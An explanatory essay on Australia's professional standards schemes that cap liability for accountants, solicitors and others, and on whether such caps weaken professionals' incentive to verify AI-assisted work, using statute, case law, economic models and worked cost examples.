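# Do liability caps for professionals weaken the incentive to use AI carefully?

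## How liability caps for professionals work in Australia

Professional standards schemes are Australian legal instruments that cap the damages a court can order certain professionals to pay, however much the client lost. Participants include accountants, solicitors, barristers, valuers, surveyors and some IT specialists. In return for the liability cap, they carry insurance and follow the rules of a professional body, which is supervised by a public regulator called the Professional Standards Councils.

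Suppose a company pays a chartered accountant $80,000 for advice on how to structure the sale of a business (all sums here are in Australian dollars). The accountant misreads the tax rules, and the company follows the advice and loses $10 million. The company sues for negligence and proves, as it must, that the accountant fell short of the care a competent professional would have taken and that this caused the loss. Ordinarily the court would award $10 million in damages to make good the loss. But the chartered accountants' scheme caps damages at $2 million for jobs with a fee below $100,000, so the court orders the accountant to pay $2 million and the company bears the other $8 million.

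The company does a little worse than that, because New South Wales' *Professional Standards Act 1994*, the statute on which the system rests, defines "damages" to include interest and the legal costs that the loser pays to the winner. If the company has $400,000 in recoverable costs, they come out of the same $2 million. The Supreme Court of New South Wales applied the rule this way in *Artistic Builders v Nash*, which is included in the Professional Standards Councils' *Case Law Regarding Professional Standards Legislation*. The losing defendants paid the amount of the cap, including costs.

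Most of the $2 million comes from the accountant's professional indemnity insurance, which pays when a client successfully claims for a professional's mistake. The accountant pays the excess (the first slice of any claim) and perhaps a higher premium afterwards. Any insurance creates some moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. The cap also leaves $8 million of the loss that neither the accountant nor the insurer will ever pay.

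### Where the law came from, and how many people it covers

According to the Professional Standards Councils' *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025), the schemes began as a response to indemnity insurers retreating from the market in the 1980s and 1990s. Clients had to choose between insured advisers, whose prices were rising, and uninsured advisers, who might be unable to pay a claim. An uninsured sole practitioner could not have paid the $10 million in the example either. New South Wales passed its Act in 1994, hoping to keep insurance affordable and give clients better professional standards in exchange. The first schemes, for engineers and solicitors, started in 1996, and Western Australia set up its own Council in 1997.

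The rest of the country followed after HIH, one of Australia's big insurers, collapsed in 2001 and indemnity cover became hard to find at a reasonable price. Victoria legislated in 2003, then Queensland, South Australia and the two territories in 2004, and Tasmania in 2005. Each state and territory now has its own Council, but ministers appoint the same 11 people to all eight, and they meet as a single body. A scheme that one Council approves can also operate in the other jurisdictions.

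At 30 June 2025 there were 18 schemes with 100,097 participants, 2.3% more than a year earlier. Chartered accountants (32,808) and New South Wales solicitors (20,832) made up more than half of the participants. Caps ranged from $750,000 for strata managers, who look after the shared parts of apartment buildings, to $75 million for the largest audits. The list includes no medical association and no longer includes the engineers.

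The Association of Australian Certifiers has since obtained a scheme, which began on 1 July 2026 and applies only in New South Wales (Professional Standards Councils, *New professional standards scheme approved*). That brings the number of associations with schemes to 19 if none has lapsed. Building surveyors, land surveyors, valuers and strata managers all obtained replacement schemes during 2026. The strata managers' scheme lasts three years instead of the usual five. In announcing it, the New South Wales Council said that approval does not mean an association has reached any particular level of professionalism (Professional Standards Councils, *Strata Community Association (NSW)*, 2026).

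### How a profession gets a cap

The New South Wales Act is the model here, and the other jurisdictions have close counterparts. An occupational association, meaning a professional body such as CPA Australia or a law society, drafts a scheme and applies to the Council of its home state. The Council advertises the draft in a daily newspaper and allows at least 21 days for comment. Section 10 then lists what it must consider before approving:

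- the comments it received
- the position of people whom the limit on liability may affect
- the nature and level of claims against the association's members
- the association's risk management strategies, and how it means to carry them out
- the cost and availability of insurance, and the standards the association sets for its members' policies

The list in section 10 has no separate item for AI or for the effect of a cap on how carefully members work. A Council could consider either subject under risk management strategies or the position of the people affected, but section 10 does not require it to form a view. The Councils are at least aware of AI as a subject, since they held a forum on it for the associations in December 2025.

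After approval, the responsible minister can publish the scheme in the government gazette, which brings it into force. Parliament can disallow the scheme, and anyone the scheme affects can ask the Supreme Court to declare it void for failing to comply with the Act. A scheme lasts five years at most, and the minister can extend it once, by up to 12 months. The association must then make a new application. A Council can review a scheme at any time, and must do so if the minister directs it to.

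Under the Act, no scheme can limit a claim to less than $500,000. Above that amount, the Council must consider the number and size of past claims and the need to protect consumers adequately. According to the Professional Standards Councils' *Professional Standards Schemes*, the aim is a cap that allows enough compensation for the vast majority of successful claims. If insurers do not sell cover up to the level of the largest past claim, the Councils may accept a lower cap, provided consumers still have adequate protection. They also commission an actuary's report on each scheme. This method is sensible when future claims resemble past ones. However, claims against professionals can take years to surface, so the claims behind a cap that the Councils approved in 2025 must come largely from work that people did without AI.

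### Who is under the cap

A scheme covers the association's members, or the classes of member that it names, and extends to their partners, officers and employees, except those who could have joined the association but did not. The Law Society of NSW (2025) warns members whose firms operate as companies that a claim against the company can exceed the cap if only the individual solicitors take part in the scheme, and that the company can join only if all its New South Wales solicitors are members.

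The cap limits a member's civil liability for "anything done or omitted" in the course of the occupation, whichever tool the member used. An accountant who pastes a wrong figure from an AI system into a client's advice has the same cap as one who adds up a column wrongly. Section 30 leaves the liability of everyone outside the scheme unchanged, so the supplier of the AI system would have a cap only by taking part in a scheme of its own, such as the Australian Computer Society's, which has a $2 million ceiling.

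### What the member must prove

The cap is a defence, and the member has to make it out. Under section 21 the member must satisfy the court that they have an insurance policy covering the liability on which the client is suing, and that the amount payable under it is at least the ceiling. A member who fails on either point owes the full loss. (The Act also permits schemes that accept business assets in place of insurance, or that set the cap at a multiple of the fee. The accountants' and solicitors' schemes below all require a policy.)

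The cap applies only if the professional's policy covers the particular liability, so an insurer's exclusion for AI-related losses could remove the cap as well as the cover. Courts have already denied professionals the cap because of ordinary defects in their insurance. In *Thomson v Golden Destiny Investments* (2015), a solicitor lost the protection because the policy was not specific enough about the period it covered. In another New South Wales case, the court found that the policies held by a group of accountants did not cover the liability at issue, so the scheme would not have protected them, though they won the case anyway.

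Professionals can also lose the cap by raising it too late. In *Dewheath v Edmunds* (2013) the court refused to let accountants raise it late in the proceedings, because the client would have run the litigation differently had it known. Other judges have been more lenient about delay, and one allowed a late amendment partly because the accountants' letterhead had mentioned the scheme all along.

The Professional Standards Councils list about fifteen entries in this collection, which dates from 2016, and warn that it may be incomplete. In several of them the professional won outright, so the cap was never applied. Cases that settle produce no judgment, so the collection cannot show how often a cap changes what clients receive.

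Even a member who proves everything required for the cap to apply may have to pay part of a claim personally. Many indemnity policies cover defence costs out of the same sum that compensates the client. The Act allows such policies, but under section 26A the member is still liable up to the full cap. If a member with a $2 million policy and a $2 million cap owes a client the full $2 million, and the defence costs $300,000, the insurer has $1.7 million left for the client and the member owes the remaining $300,000.

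### One cap for each claim

The cap applies separately to each cause of action, which is the set of facts that entitles one claimant to sue. Under the express terms of section 29, the cap limits a single claim, not the total of all claims arising from one event. If a firm gives the same bad advice to ten unconnected clients, and each loses $2 million, the firm owes $20 million. To stop claimants from multiplying the cap, the section also treats people with a joint interest in a claim as one claimant, and a client who sues three partners of the same firm over one event as having one claim.

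This matters for AI because one faulty system can put the same error into many jobs. But the ACT Government's *Civil Law (Wrongs) CPA Australia Ltd Professional Standards (Accountants) Scheme 2025* (2025) defines a cause of action to include all causes of action "arising from the same source or originating cause". A firm facing fifty claims over one faulty AI tool might therefore argue that they share an originating cause and fall under a single cap. The argument looks weak, since a scheme limits liability only to the extent that the Act provides, and section 29 supports the opposite reading.

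When several parties share the blame, the amount a professional pays also depends on whether the court divides responsibility before or after applying the cap. In *Pedulla v Panetta* (2011), the court divided responsibility among the wrongdoers first, then applied the solicitor's cap. Under that approach, a solicitor with a $1.5 million cap who is 40% responsible for a $10 million loss would have a $4 million share and pay $1.5 million.

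### The current ceilings

Chartered accountants' liability caps depend on the fee for the job. The *Civil Law (Wrongs) Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand Professional Standards Scheme* (ACT Government, 2025), in force since 13 July 2025, sets caps from $2 million for fees under $100,000 to $75 million for fees of $2.5 million or more, the same range as under the previous scheme. Caps above $20 million apply only to audits. CPA Australia and the Law Society of NSW base their caps on the size of the practice instead.

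| Scheme | What decides the ceiling | Audit work | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartered accountants, to July 2030 | Fee under $100,000 | $2m | $2m |
| Chartered accountants | Fee from $100,000 to under $300,000 | $5m | $5m |
| Chartered accountants | Fee from $300,000 to under $500,000 | $10m | $10m |
| Chartered accountants | Fee from $500,000 to under $1m | $20m | $20m |
| Chartered accountants | Fee from $1m to under $2.5m | $50m | $20m |
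| Chartered accountants | Fee of $2.5m or more | $75m | $20m |
| CPA Australia, to August 2030 | Practice income under $10m a year | $2m | $2m |
| CPA Australia | Practice income from $10m to $20m | $10m | $10m |
| CPA Australia | Practice income over $20m | $75m | $20m |
| Law Society of NSW, to November 2029 | Up to 20 principals and income up to $10m | None | $1.5m |
| Law Society of NSW | More than 20 principals, or income over $10m | None | $10m |

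For CPA Australia, "audit work" also includes some work that feeds into a company's financial report or that the law requires a company to file with a regulator, but not tax returns. "Other work" includes insolvency, tax and consulting. For insolvency work, the chartered accountants' scheme generally takes the fee to be the practice's highest annual total from such work over the previous three years. A professional covered by two schemes with different caps has the higher cap.

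The fee-based scale protects clients unevenly. Liability is capped at 30 times the fee for a $2.5 million audit, but at four times the fee for a $5 million consulting job, because the scale for consulting stops at $20 million.

Tying the cap to the fee can also shift risk onto clients if AI makes professional work cheaper. If a firm that charged $120,000 for a valuation model now charges $90,000 because AI does much of the drafting, the cap falls from $5 million to $2 million. The client relies on the model as before and could lose just as much, but would now bear up to $3 million more of the loss, and may well not have noticed. The two schemes that base their caps on practice size do not have this effect, at least for any single job.

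### Telling the client, and bargaining over the cap

Section 33 requires members to disclose that their liability is capped on every document they give to clients or prospective clients to promote themselves, including ordinary official correspondence. Breach is an offence with a fine of up to 50 penalty units, the unit Australian statutes use to set fines. The prescribed sentence is "Liability limited by a scheme approved under professional standards legislation." The Law Society tells solicitors to put it on letters, emails, invoices and websites, in type no smaller than 8-point Times New Roman.

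The sentence does not state the amount of the cap. To find it, a client must ask the association or download the scheme, as the Professional Standards Councils' *Limited liability explained* suggests. Under the chartered accountants' scheme, the client must then work out which band the fee falls into. Businesses that buy advice often will already know this, but probably few small clients do.

The only penalty in the New South Wales section for failing to disclose a cap is a fine. Elsewhere, professionals who don't disclose their cap can lose it, according to the law firm CBP's *Professionals must disclose their limited liability and ensure eligibility for insurance schemes*. One group of accountants had no cap on their liability for audits they did in Victoria for clients who lived in New South Wales. They had given notice under the New South Wales scheme, but the court held that Victorian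 law governed, and one of them had not made the disclosure that the Victorian Act required.

A client cannot negotiate the cap away, because section 50 applies the Act "despite any contract to the contrary". A member can opt out only through an exemption that the scheme allows, and chartered accountants can get one only if meeting the insurance requirement would cause them financial hardship. However, the association may raise the cap if a member applies, either for all of that member's work or for a particular client or matter. The Law Society of NSW (2026) publishes guidelines for such applications and has no upper limit, while the chartered accountants' limit is $75 million. A firm that wants government contracts may have a good reason to apply.

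The client has no right to apply for a higher cap. A company willing to pay more for $10 million of protection has to persuade its adviser to apply and to buy the extra insurance, and the association has to agree.

### What the caps do not reach

Section 5 excludes several kinds of liability from the schemes, mainly liability for death and personal injury, breach of trust, and fraud or dishonesty. It also excludes certain claims under the state's land title legislation. The personal injury exclusion does not apply to a lawyer who mishandles a client's injury claim, so the lawyer's liability stays capped, because the client's loss is the compensation the lawyer failed to win.

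The exclusion for dishonesty became a public issue in mid-2026, after whistleblowers gave a parliamentary committee evidence of unethical conduct at PwC and KPMG, two of the four largest accounting firms. Some press reports suggested that partners who had breached their clients' trust could still use the cap to limit their liability. The Professional Standards Councils replied that the cap would not protect such partners, and that they might also lose their insurance. Jha (2026) reported in July, in *Australia considers tougher oversight and possible break up of 'Big Four'*, that the country was also considering major reforms to the sector.

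An adviser who relies on an AI system's output without checking it is negligent, and the cap applies. If the adviser assures the client that someone has checked the output, knowing that no one has, that may well be dishonest, and the cap does not cover dishonesty. The client would have to prove what the adviser knew, which would be difficult.

### Claims under federal law

A client whose negligence claim is capped might instead sue under federal law for losses from misleading or deceptive conduct, which often covers bad advice as well. A state scheme cannot by itself limit a federal claim, so for the first decade of the system clients could use this to get around the cap. In 2004 the federal parliament amended the Corporations Act to allow limits on these damages (Australian Government, 2004). The general competition and consumer statute and the statute governing the financial services regulator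 now contain parallel provisions.

State approval of a scheme does not automatically bring the federal limits into effect, because regulations must also name the scheme. According to the explanatory statement to the Australian Government's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Professional Standards Schemes) Regulations 2025* (2025), which added the current chartered accountants' scheme, the purpose is to stop people using the federal Acts to get around the cap. By June 2025 the regulations named 17 of the 18 schemes, all but the strata managers' scheme. A strata manager's liability for a mistake could therefore be capped in a negligence claim but not in a federal claim for misleading conduct.

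Delay can leave a similar gap in the cap. CPA Australia's new scheme began on 21 August 2025, a day after the old one expired, but the Australian Government's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Professional Standards Schemes No. 2) Regulations 2025* (2025), which extended it to federal claims, took effect only at the end of November. A client who suffered a large loss from advice a CPA gave in those three months would have good reason to plead misleading conduct and argue that no federal cap was in place.

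## The argument that caps weaken care

In the earlier example of the accountant's bad tax advice, the cap left the client with $8 million of a $10 million loss. The economic case against caps concerns the firm's earlier decision about how much to spend on checking its advice. The firm would pay for all of the checking, but most of the loss that checking might prevent would fall on the client.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gave this argument its standard form. Shavell calls people judgment-proof when they could cause more harm than they could pay for. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat that accident as if it would cost $30,000, because that is all they can lose. They will take too little care and engage in too many risky activities. Shavell's example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing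 billions in losses.

A liability cap limits what a rich firm must pay, which puts it in the same position as a firm too poor to pay full damages. *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) treats caps, corporate limited liability and lack of money as one problem. For a professional firm, the equivalent of building the nuclear plant might be giving an AI system a job that needs a specialist.

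### How much checking a firm will pay for

Let x be what the firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an error that harms the client, L the client's loss and C the cap. More care lowers the chance of error, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. Under strict liability, where the firm pays for the loss however careful it was, the firm's expected cost is

x + p(x)·min(L, C)

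where min(L, C) means whichever of the two is smaller. The cost to the firm and the client together is x + p(x)·L. If the loss is below the cap, the two formulas are the same and the cap changes nothing.

A firm that wants to minimise its costs keeps spending on care until another dollar of checking would save less than a dollar of expected damages. With a possible loss of $10 million and no cap, the extra dollar is worth spending if it cuts the chance of error by more than one in ten million. A $2 million cap raises that threshold to one in two million, five times as much. Because each extra dollar of checking reduces the chance of error by less than the last, the firm stops spending sooner. If p(x) is the chance of error after spending x on care, the firm stops where 1 = −p′(x)·L for an uncapped loss L and where 1 = −p′(x)·C under a cap C, so a lower cap leads to less care.

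A cap can weaken care even if it meets the Councils' aim of covering the vast majority of successful claims in full, because the few largest losses can make up much of the total. Suppose nine errors in ten cost the client $500,000 and the tenth costs $10 million. Under a $2 million cap, the firm pays 90% of clients in full. But the average loss is $1.45 million and the firm's average payment is only $650,000, so the firm counts less than half of the harm when it decides how much to check. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest prove more generally that when losses vary at random, any cap that some of them exceed leads to too little care.

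### A worked example: checking an AI draft

Suppose a firm uses AI to draft advice, and a mistake could cost the client $10 million. (The figures are invented.) A light check, in which a partner reads the draft and tests a few references, costs $5,000 and leaves a 0.5% chance that such a mistake survives. Full verification, in which someone qualified traces every figure and authority to its source, costs $25,000 and leaves a 0.1% chance.

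For the firm and the client together, the light check costs $5,000 plus 0.5% of $10 million, or $55,000. Full verification costs $25,000 plus $10,000, or $35,000, which is $20,000 less.

The table gives the firm's own expected cost. Under the negligence rule, a professional pays only if their care fell below the required standard. The negligence column assumes that a court would find full verification careful and the light check careless.

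| Cap | Light check, either rule | Full verification, strict liability | Full verification, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $55,000 | $35,000 | $25,000 |
| $2m | $15,000 | $27,000 | $25,000 |
| $4m | $25,000 | $29,000 | $25,000 |
| $5m | $30,000 | $30,000 | $25,000 |

With a $2 million cap, the firm prefers the light check under either rule. It returns to full verification once the cap exceeds $4 million under negligence or $5 million under strict liability.

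The thresholds come from dividing the extra cost of verification, $20,000, by the reduction in the firm's chance of having to pay. Under negligence, full verification removes the whole 0.5% chance, so the threshold is $4 million. Under strict liability, it removes only 0.4 percentage points, so the threshold is $5 million. The size of the client's loss does not affect the calculation as long as it exceeds the threshold, so a client with $100 million at risk gets the same light check as one with $10 million.

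By the same arithmetic, under a negligence rule, a firm with a $2 million cap and a 0.5% chance of error will pay up to $10,000 for extra checking. If better tools brought the extra cost of full verification below $10,000, the cap would not weaken care in this example. The argument therefore applies most strongly to errors that are rare and expensive to find.

Under schemes that tie the cap to the fee, AI drafting can lower the fee enough to move a chartered accountant from the $5 million cap to the $2 million one. In the example, this takes the firm from above the negligence threshold to below it. On these numbers, the firm would stop verifying just as it began to rely on AI.

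### Why care can fall suddenly

Under strict liability, a firm that can choose any level of care will spend slightly less on it with each small cut in the cap. Under negligence, a firm that meets the standard of care owes nothing, so its expected damages drop from p(x)·C to zero at that point. This saving can make careful work worthwhile even when the cap is well below the client's loss, which is why Shavell found the judgment-proof problem less severe under negligence.

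If the cap is low enough, however, the saving is too small to pay for the extra care. The firm then spends some lower amount, as it would under strict liability, and accepts the risk of a claim. *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) shows this in graphs, where care rises gradually with the amount at stake and then jumps to the full standard at a threshold. Care drops just as abruptly when a cap is lowered past that threshold. In the AI example, cutting a cap from $4.1 million to $3.9 million would make a ruinous error five times as likely, while cutting it from $10 million to $5 million would have no effect because both amounts are above the threshold.

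In practice, a negligence rule may preserve the incentive to take care less well than this, because the client must also prove that the carelessness caused the loss. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* adds this requirement to a model of liability caps. Of every five errors that survive a light check, one would also have survived full verification, and the firm can escape liability for that one. Its chance of having to pay for careless work is then 0.4%, so the threshold rises from $4 million to $5 million and negligence loses its advantage over strict liability. Australian clients must prove causation, so $5 million is probably the better figure wherever a court can tell which errors a full check would have caught, which should often be easy with a false citation.

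Sometimes a court cannot tell whether carelessness caused the loss. Stremitzer and Tabbach (2014) note in *The Robustness Case for Proportional Liability* that courts often award full damages in such cases, which would put the threshold back at $4 million. A court that strictly required the client to show that carelessness was more likely than not the cause would also award full damages here, because the probability that it was the cause is 80%.

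That strict test can also remove the incentive to verify. Suppose the AI system's errors are so hard to spot that full verification leaves a 0.26% chance of a loss instead of 0.1%. Verification is still worth doing, because its total cost is $51,000, compared with $55,000 for the light check. But the probability that the light check caused any given loss is now 48%, so the client would lose every case. The firm would then have no financial reason to verify, with or without a cap.

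### Keeping losses small

Some precautions limit the damage an error does without making the error less likely. For example, a firm might deliver an AI-assisted valuation in stages, with an independent review before the client commits most of its money. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest found that caps weaken this kind of care more than care that prevents errors. If a loss will exceed the cap even with these precautions, the firm pays the same amount however large the loss becomes, so it has no reason to spend money on limiting it.

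Suppose the chance of an error is 1%, and spending $20,000 on staging would reduce the loss from $10 million to $3 million. Without a cap, a strictly liable firm would spend the money, because staging cuts its expected cost from $100,000 to $50,000. With a $4 million cap it would not, even though the cap is higher than the contained loss, because its expected cost is $40,000 without staging and $50,000 with it. By Dari Mattiacci and de Geest's formulas, the cap would have to reach $5 million under strict liability, or $2 million under negligence, for the firm to choose staging. A firm that doesn't contain losses may also spend too much on preventing errors, since each error costs it more than a contained one would.

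### Errors that never lead to a claim

In the example so far, every client who suffers a loss sues and recovers up to the cap. In practice, some will never discover the mistake, and others will decide that a lawsuit is not worth the trouble. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan model this as a proportional cut in the firm's chance of paying, which compounds the effect of the cap. If only half of the losses in the AI example led to a successful claim, the negligence threshold would double from $4 million to $8 million. A firm with no cap would still verify, because the light check would cost it $30,000, including expected liability, and verifying would cost $25,000. A firm with a $5 million cap would verify if every client sued, but with half of the claims missing it would stop, because the light check would cost it only $17,500.

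*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives another reason to expect too little checking of AI work. Each firm bears the full cost of its own verification, but the resulting precedents, tools and safety knowledge help everyone who uses AI. In the paper's model, firms verify too little whenever liability is imperfect. A cap is one way liability becomes imperfect, though the shortfall would exist without caps.

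In principle, holding the company that supplies the AI system liable could restore some of the lost incentive for care. Shavell suggested extending liability to parties who have assets at stake and can control the risk, and an AI supplier can affect how often its system errs. But many suppliers are hard to hold liable. According to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), companies that sell AI legal services frequently limit their liability by contract, and many are young firms with little money, which makes them judgment-proof too.

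### What the firm would stand to lose without a cap

Comparing a capped firm with one that pays for the whole loss makes uncapped liability look more effective than it is, since many professionals could never pay that much. An uninsured sole practitioner with $300,000 in assets would treat the $10 million loss as a $300,000 loss. At a 0.5% chance of error, that justifies spending only $1,500 on extra checking, compared with $10,000 for a firm that really has $2 million at stake.

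A scheme that requires insurance up to the cap could therefore raise the amount at stake. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person's expected liability is $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the person pays a premium of $5,000. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves $100 without insurance and $500 with it, as long as the insurer can see the extra care and lower the premium. If the insurer cannot see the extra care, compulsory cover weakens care instead.

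This is a good reply for small practices, but it defends compulsory insurance rather than caps. A law could require a $2 million policy without capping liability. The cap itself encourages care only if the insurance would be unavailable or unaffordable without it, which is roughly what the professions said in the 1990s. The reply fails for a large firm with insurance and assets far above its cap, because the cap can only reduce what the firm stands to lose.

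Some theorists have found that firms short of money may take too much care. Money spent on precautions is money that a bankrupt firm would have lost to the client anyway, so precautions come at a discount. The point goes back to the economist Randolph Beard, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) raises it about companies that develop advanced AI. MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* likewise concludes that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when care costs money. Neither result applies well to a capped firm because, as Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out, a statutory cap stays the same however much the firm spends on precautions. Even for a firm facing bankruptcy, the discount equals the chance of an accident, which is 0.5% in the AI example.

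### Clients who can pay for care

The electricity company in Shavell's example harms strangers, but most of the people a professional harms are clients who chose and paid the firm. In the 2005 paper, Shavell notes that customers who understand a risk will consider it when they buy, which gives sellers a reason to reduce it.

In the AI example, under negligence with a $2 million cap, moving from the light check to full verification costs the firm an extra $10,000 in expectation but reduces the client's uncompensated expected loss from $40,000 to $10,000. Any additional fee between $10,000 and $30,000 would therefore leave both better off, and Australian law does not stop a client from paying for a more thorough job.

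This protection works only if the client knows about the risk and can tell whether the firm checked its work properly. A finished report looks much the same after a light check as after a full one, and the prescribed disclosure sentence doesn't cover how the firm checks its drafts. Large companies with their own lawyers may be able to ask for evidence of verification, such as a log of sources, but the protection is probably weak for small clients.

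### When unlimited liability leads to too much caution

Courts judge care after something has gone wrong, and hindsight can make a reasonable check look careless. Stremitzer and Tabbach treat this as a standard of care set higher than its benefits justify.

Suppose the AI example has a third option, in which two specialists separately redo the whole job for $32,000 and leave a 0.05% chance of error. The total cost is $37,000, so full verification at $35,000 is still the best choice. Now suppose that a court, knowing that an error got through, would make any firm that had not redone the job pay for the error. A firm with no cap would redo the job, because $32,000 is less than the $35,000 it would expect to pay with full verification. With a $6 million cap, the firm's expected cost of full verification falls to $31,000, so it chooses full verification. In this example, a cap improves care only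 if it is between $5 million and $7 million. With a $2 million cap, the firm goes back to the light check.

The requirement to prove causation weakens this defence of caps. Stremitzer and Tabbach show that firms able to pay no longer overspend when a careless firm owes only for the harm its carelessness caused. Half the errors that survive full verification would have survived the third option too, so a firm with no cap would expect to pay $30,000 for full verification and would choose it.

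The risk of ruin could also drive people out of useful work. Shavell expected risk-averse people who face the whole loss to take more care than is ideal, and showed that a high insurance requirement can exclude people whose work is worth more than the harm it risks. A sole practitioner who had to buy $10 million of cover to prepare a modest tax opinion might well give up that kind of work. This supports keeping compulsory cover affordable, and it also supports a cap if practitioners would otherwise leave for fear of losing their homes.

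Auditors have made the same argument on a larger scale, saying that a single judgment could destroy one of the four firms that dominate the market. In 2008 the European Commission recommended that member states limit auditors' liability. Giudici (2010), in *Auditors' Multi-Layered Liability Regime*, called this bad policy. Auditors owe duties to several groups, including the company and its investors, and Giudici concluded that nobody can work out the ideal level of deterrence across all of them. Giudici accepts that mandatory limits may be justified for claims by investors who trade a company's shares, where one trader's loss is often another's gain. Where the parties can bargain freely, Giudici would let them set liability themselves. That counts against the Australian rule that a client cannot negotiate the cap away.

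### Reputation and discipline

A firm that makes a $10 million mistake pays damages and also loses business afterwards. If that business is worth R, the error costs the firm min(L, C) + R. In the AI example, with a $2 million cap, an R of $2 million is enough to restore full verification if clients leave only when a court finds the firm negligent. If they leave after any serious error, R has to be $2.5 million. A large firm with a famous name could easily lose that much business, but a small practice with annual fees of a few hundred thousand dollars could not. A confidential settlement may also keep the mistake out of public view.

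Giudici argues that the accounting scandals of 2001 to 2003 showed that reputation alone is insufficient. Theory suggests that adding modest damages to the threat of lost reputation can lower audit quality. Rothenberg (2016), in *Auditor Reputation Losses, Legal Liability Damages, and Standards*, modelled an auditor who loses future clients after a failed audit. Reputation alone leads this auditor to do costly, careful work, but clients come to expect it and give no extra credit for it. If the law then introduces modest damages for breaching auditing standards, the auditor may breach them on purpose, paying the occasional award in exchange for cheaper audits.

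The result holds only when damages are fairly small, and it comes from a single stylised model. By contrast, in an earlier model by Bigus, which Rothenberg discusses, auditors with strong reputations to protect may do more checking than is worthwhile, and a cap could help. It is hard to settle by theory how much a capped firm's reputation makes up for the missing damages.

Discipline by a professional body has an advantage over damages and reputation because it can act before a loss occurs. Suppose an association reviewed enough files to have a 5% chance of discovering that a firm had skipped verification, and the penalty cost the firm $300,000. The expected cost of skipping would rise by $15,000, which is more than the $10,000 the firm saves by using the light check under a $2 million cap. Shavell argued that direct regulation can correct weak incentives, but only as well as the regulator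 can work out what care to require.

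## The argument that professional standards schemes make up for the cap

Defenders of the Australian schemes rely on supervision and discipline by professional bodies, which they see as given in exchange for the liability cap. The Professional Standards Councils call their system "meta-regulatory", meaning that they regulate the occupational associations, which regulate their members. An association with a scheme must keep raising its members' standards and deal with risks to clients. The Law Society of NSW (2025) describes the objectives of its own scheme as "reciprocal".

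The law of negligence creates none of these duties. Under that law, a firm with unlimited liability can skip training, keep its files closed to outsiders and decide for itself how much checking an AI draft needs. Accountants can avoid professional supervision altogether. The Institute of Public Accountants (IPA) told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that thousands of people call themselves accountants without being subject to any accountability framework, according to *Professional bodies and standards*, a chapter of the inquiry's 2024 report. The cap gives such people a reason to join an association. In an interview for Cooper, Breakey and Sampford's *Benefits of Professional Standards Schemes* (2025), Adam Awty, chief executive of the Law Institute of Victoria, called the scheme a "hook" that keeps people in a voluntary organisation. Without the caps, some members would probably leave,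 and their work would then get less scrutiny.

It is hard to say how much the schemes add. The five associations in that study have had schemes for 12 to 29 years, and their officials often could not tell whether the scheme had shaped their standards or only supported existing ones. Solicitors need a practising certificate and answer to a public regulator whether or not their liability is capped. Only the duties that would disappear if the cap were removed can make up for it, and there are fewer of these than the associations usually list.

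### Whether the duties could catch careless use of AI

Some professionals misuse AI because they don't realise that a fluent draft can contain invented figures or citations. Others know this and decide that full checking costs too much. The economic case against caps concerns the firms that know the risk, so a duty that only informs members does not answer it.

Training is mostly a duty of that sort. Associations must require continuing education, and the valuers' association makes its members take a risk management module every three years. A module on AI would be easy to add and would probably prevent some mistakes, because many practitioners are still learning how these new tools fail. It would not change the costs for a firm that had already decided a light check was cheaper. Where sessions are optional, the people who most need them may stay away. Andrew Best, who manages professional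 standards at the IPA, told Cooper and colleagues that members skip risk management sessions because they think they already know how to do it.

Risk management plans could reach further. Each association has to give the Councils a strategy that includes the risk management it requires inside members' firms, and cybersecurity is a precedent for applying this to a new technology. The Law Institute of Victoria met every quarter with the state's legal regulator and the solicitors' compulsory insurer to discuss cyber risks, and it worked with the regulator on a set of minimum precautions for firms. Each year it also asks participants whether they have policies for certain mandatory risks. An equivalent for AI might require a named person to trace every figure and authority in an AI-assisted draft to its source before the advice goes out, and the yearly questionnaire could ask who that person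 is. A careless firm could still give a false answer, but lying to its association is riskier than skipping a check that nobody had asked about.

The associations did not describe anything this specific to Cooper and colleagues. Their officials named AI as the main emerging challenge, but the only responses they mentioned were advice and encouragement. The Law Institute wants practitioners to take an informed approach to AI, and the valuers' institute wants to help members get comfortable with it. Bobbie Wan of the Law Society of NSW thought that the solicitors' conduct rules were broad enough to cover new technology and that supervision was already part of the profession's culture. British regulators seem to have taken a similar approach. The law firm Beale & Co reads guidance issued by Britain's audit regulator in March 2026 and its barristers' regulator in May as bringing AI within existing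 risk frameworks. Wan is right that a solicitor who files an invented case has already broken the rules. A specific rule would mainly help reviewers know what evidence to ask for.

Root cause analysis, which the Councils have promoted since 2019, traces a complaint or claim back to the reason it happened. When CPA Australia's assessors find a failing in a practice, they ask the member a series of "why" questions. For an AI error, these might trace a wrong tax rate to a draft that nobody compared with the legislation, and that lapse to a budget that allowed one hour for review. The budget is the part the cap could have influenced. But the Councils report that only 61% of associations (11 of 18) used elements of the method in 2024, the same share as in 2023, and they think some associations need to understand it better. The analysis also can't begin until someone finds a failing, so it does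 little about AI errors that pass unnoticed.

Associations also report claims and complaints to the Councils every year, and must account for any claim above half of the cap. There were 26 such claims in 2024, compared with 13 in 2023 and 10 in 2022. Accountants had 15 of the 2024 claims, up from 7 the year before, and solicitors had 11, up from 6. These counts are small, so the increase may be chance. The Councils publish the causes in broad groups, and the largest group in 2024 (49%) was negligence in communication, advice or administration. An invented citation would probably go into that group along with a badly worded letter, so nobody reading the figures could tell them apart. Firms will also have settled into their habits with AI by the time the claims appear.

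### Reviews and fines

Quality reviews have the best chance of catching careless AI use, because a reviewer can open a file before any client has lost money and ask for proof that someone checked the draft. The IPA reviews its members' practices every three to six years, depending on the services they provide. A reviewer will find little if the firm keeps no record of its checks, and Best said that the IPA has much more to do to teach members to document their risk management.

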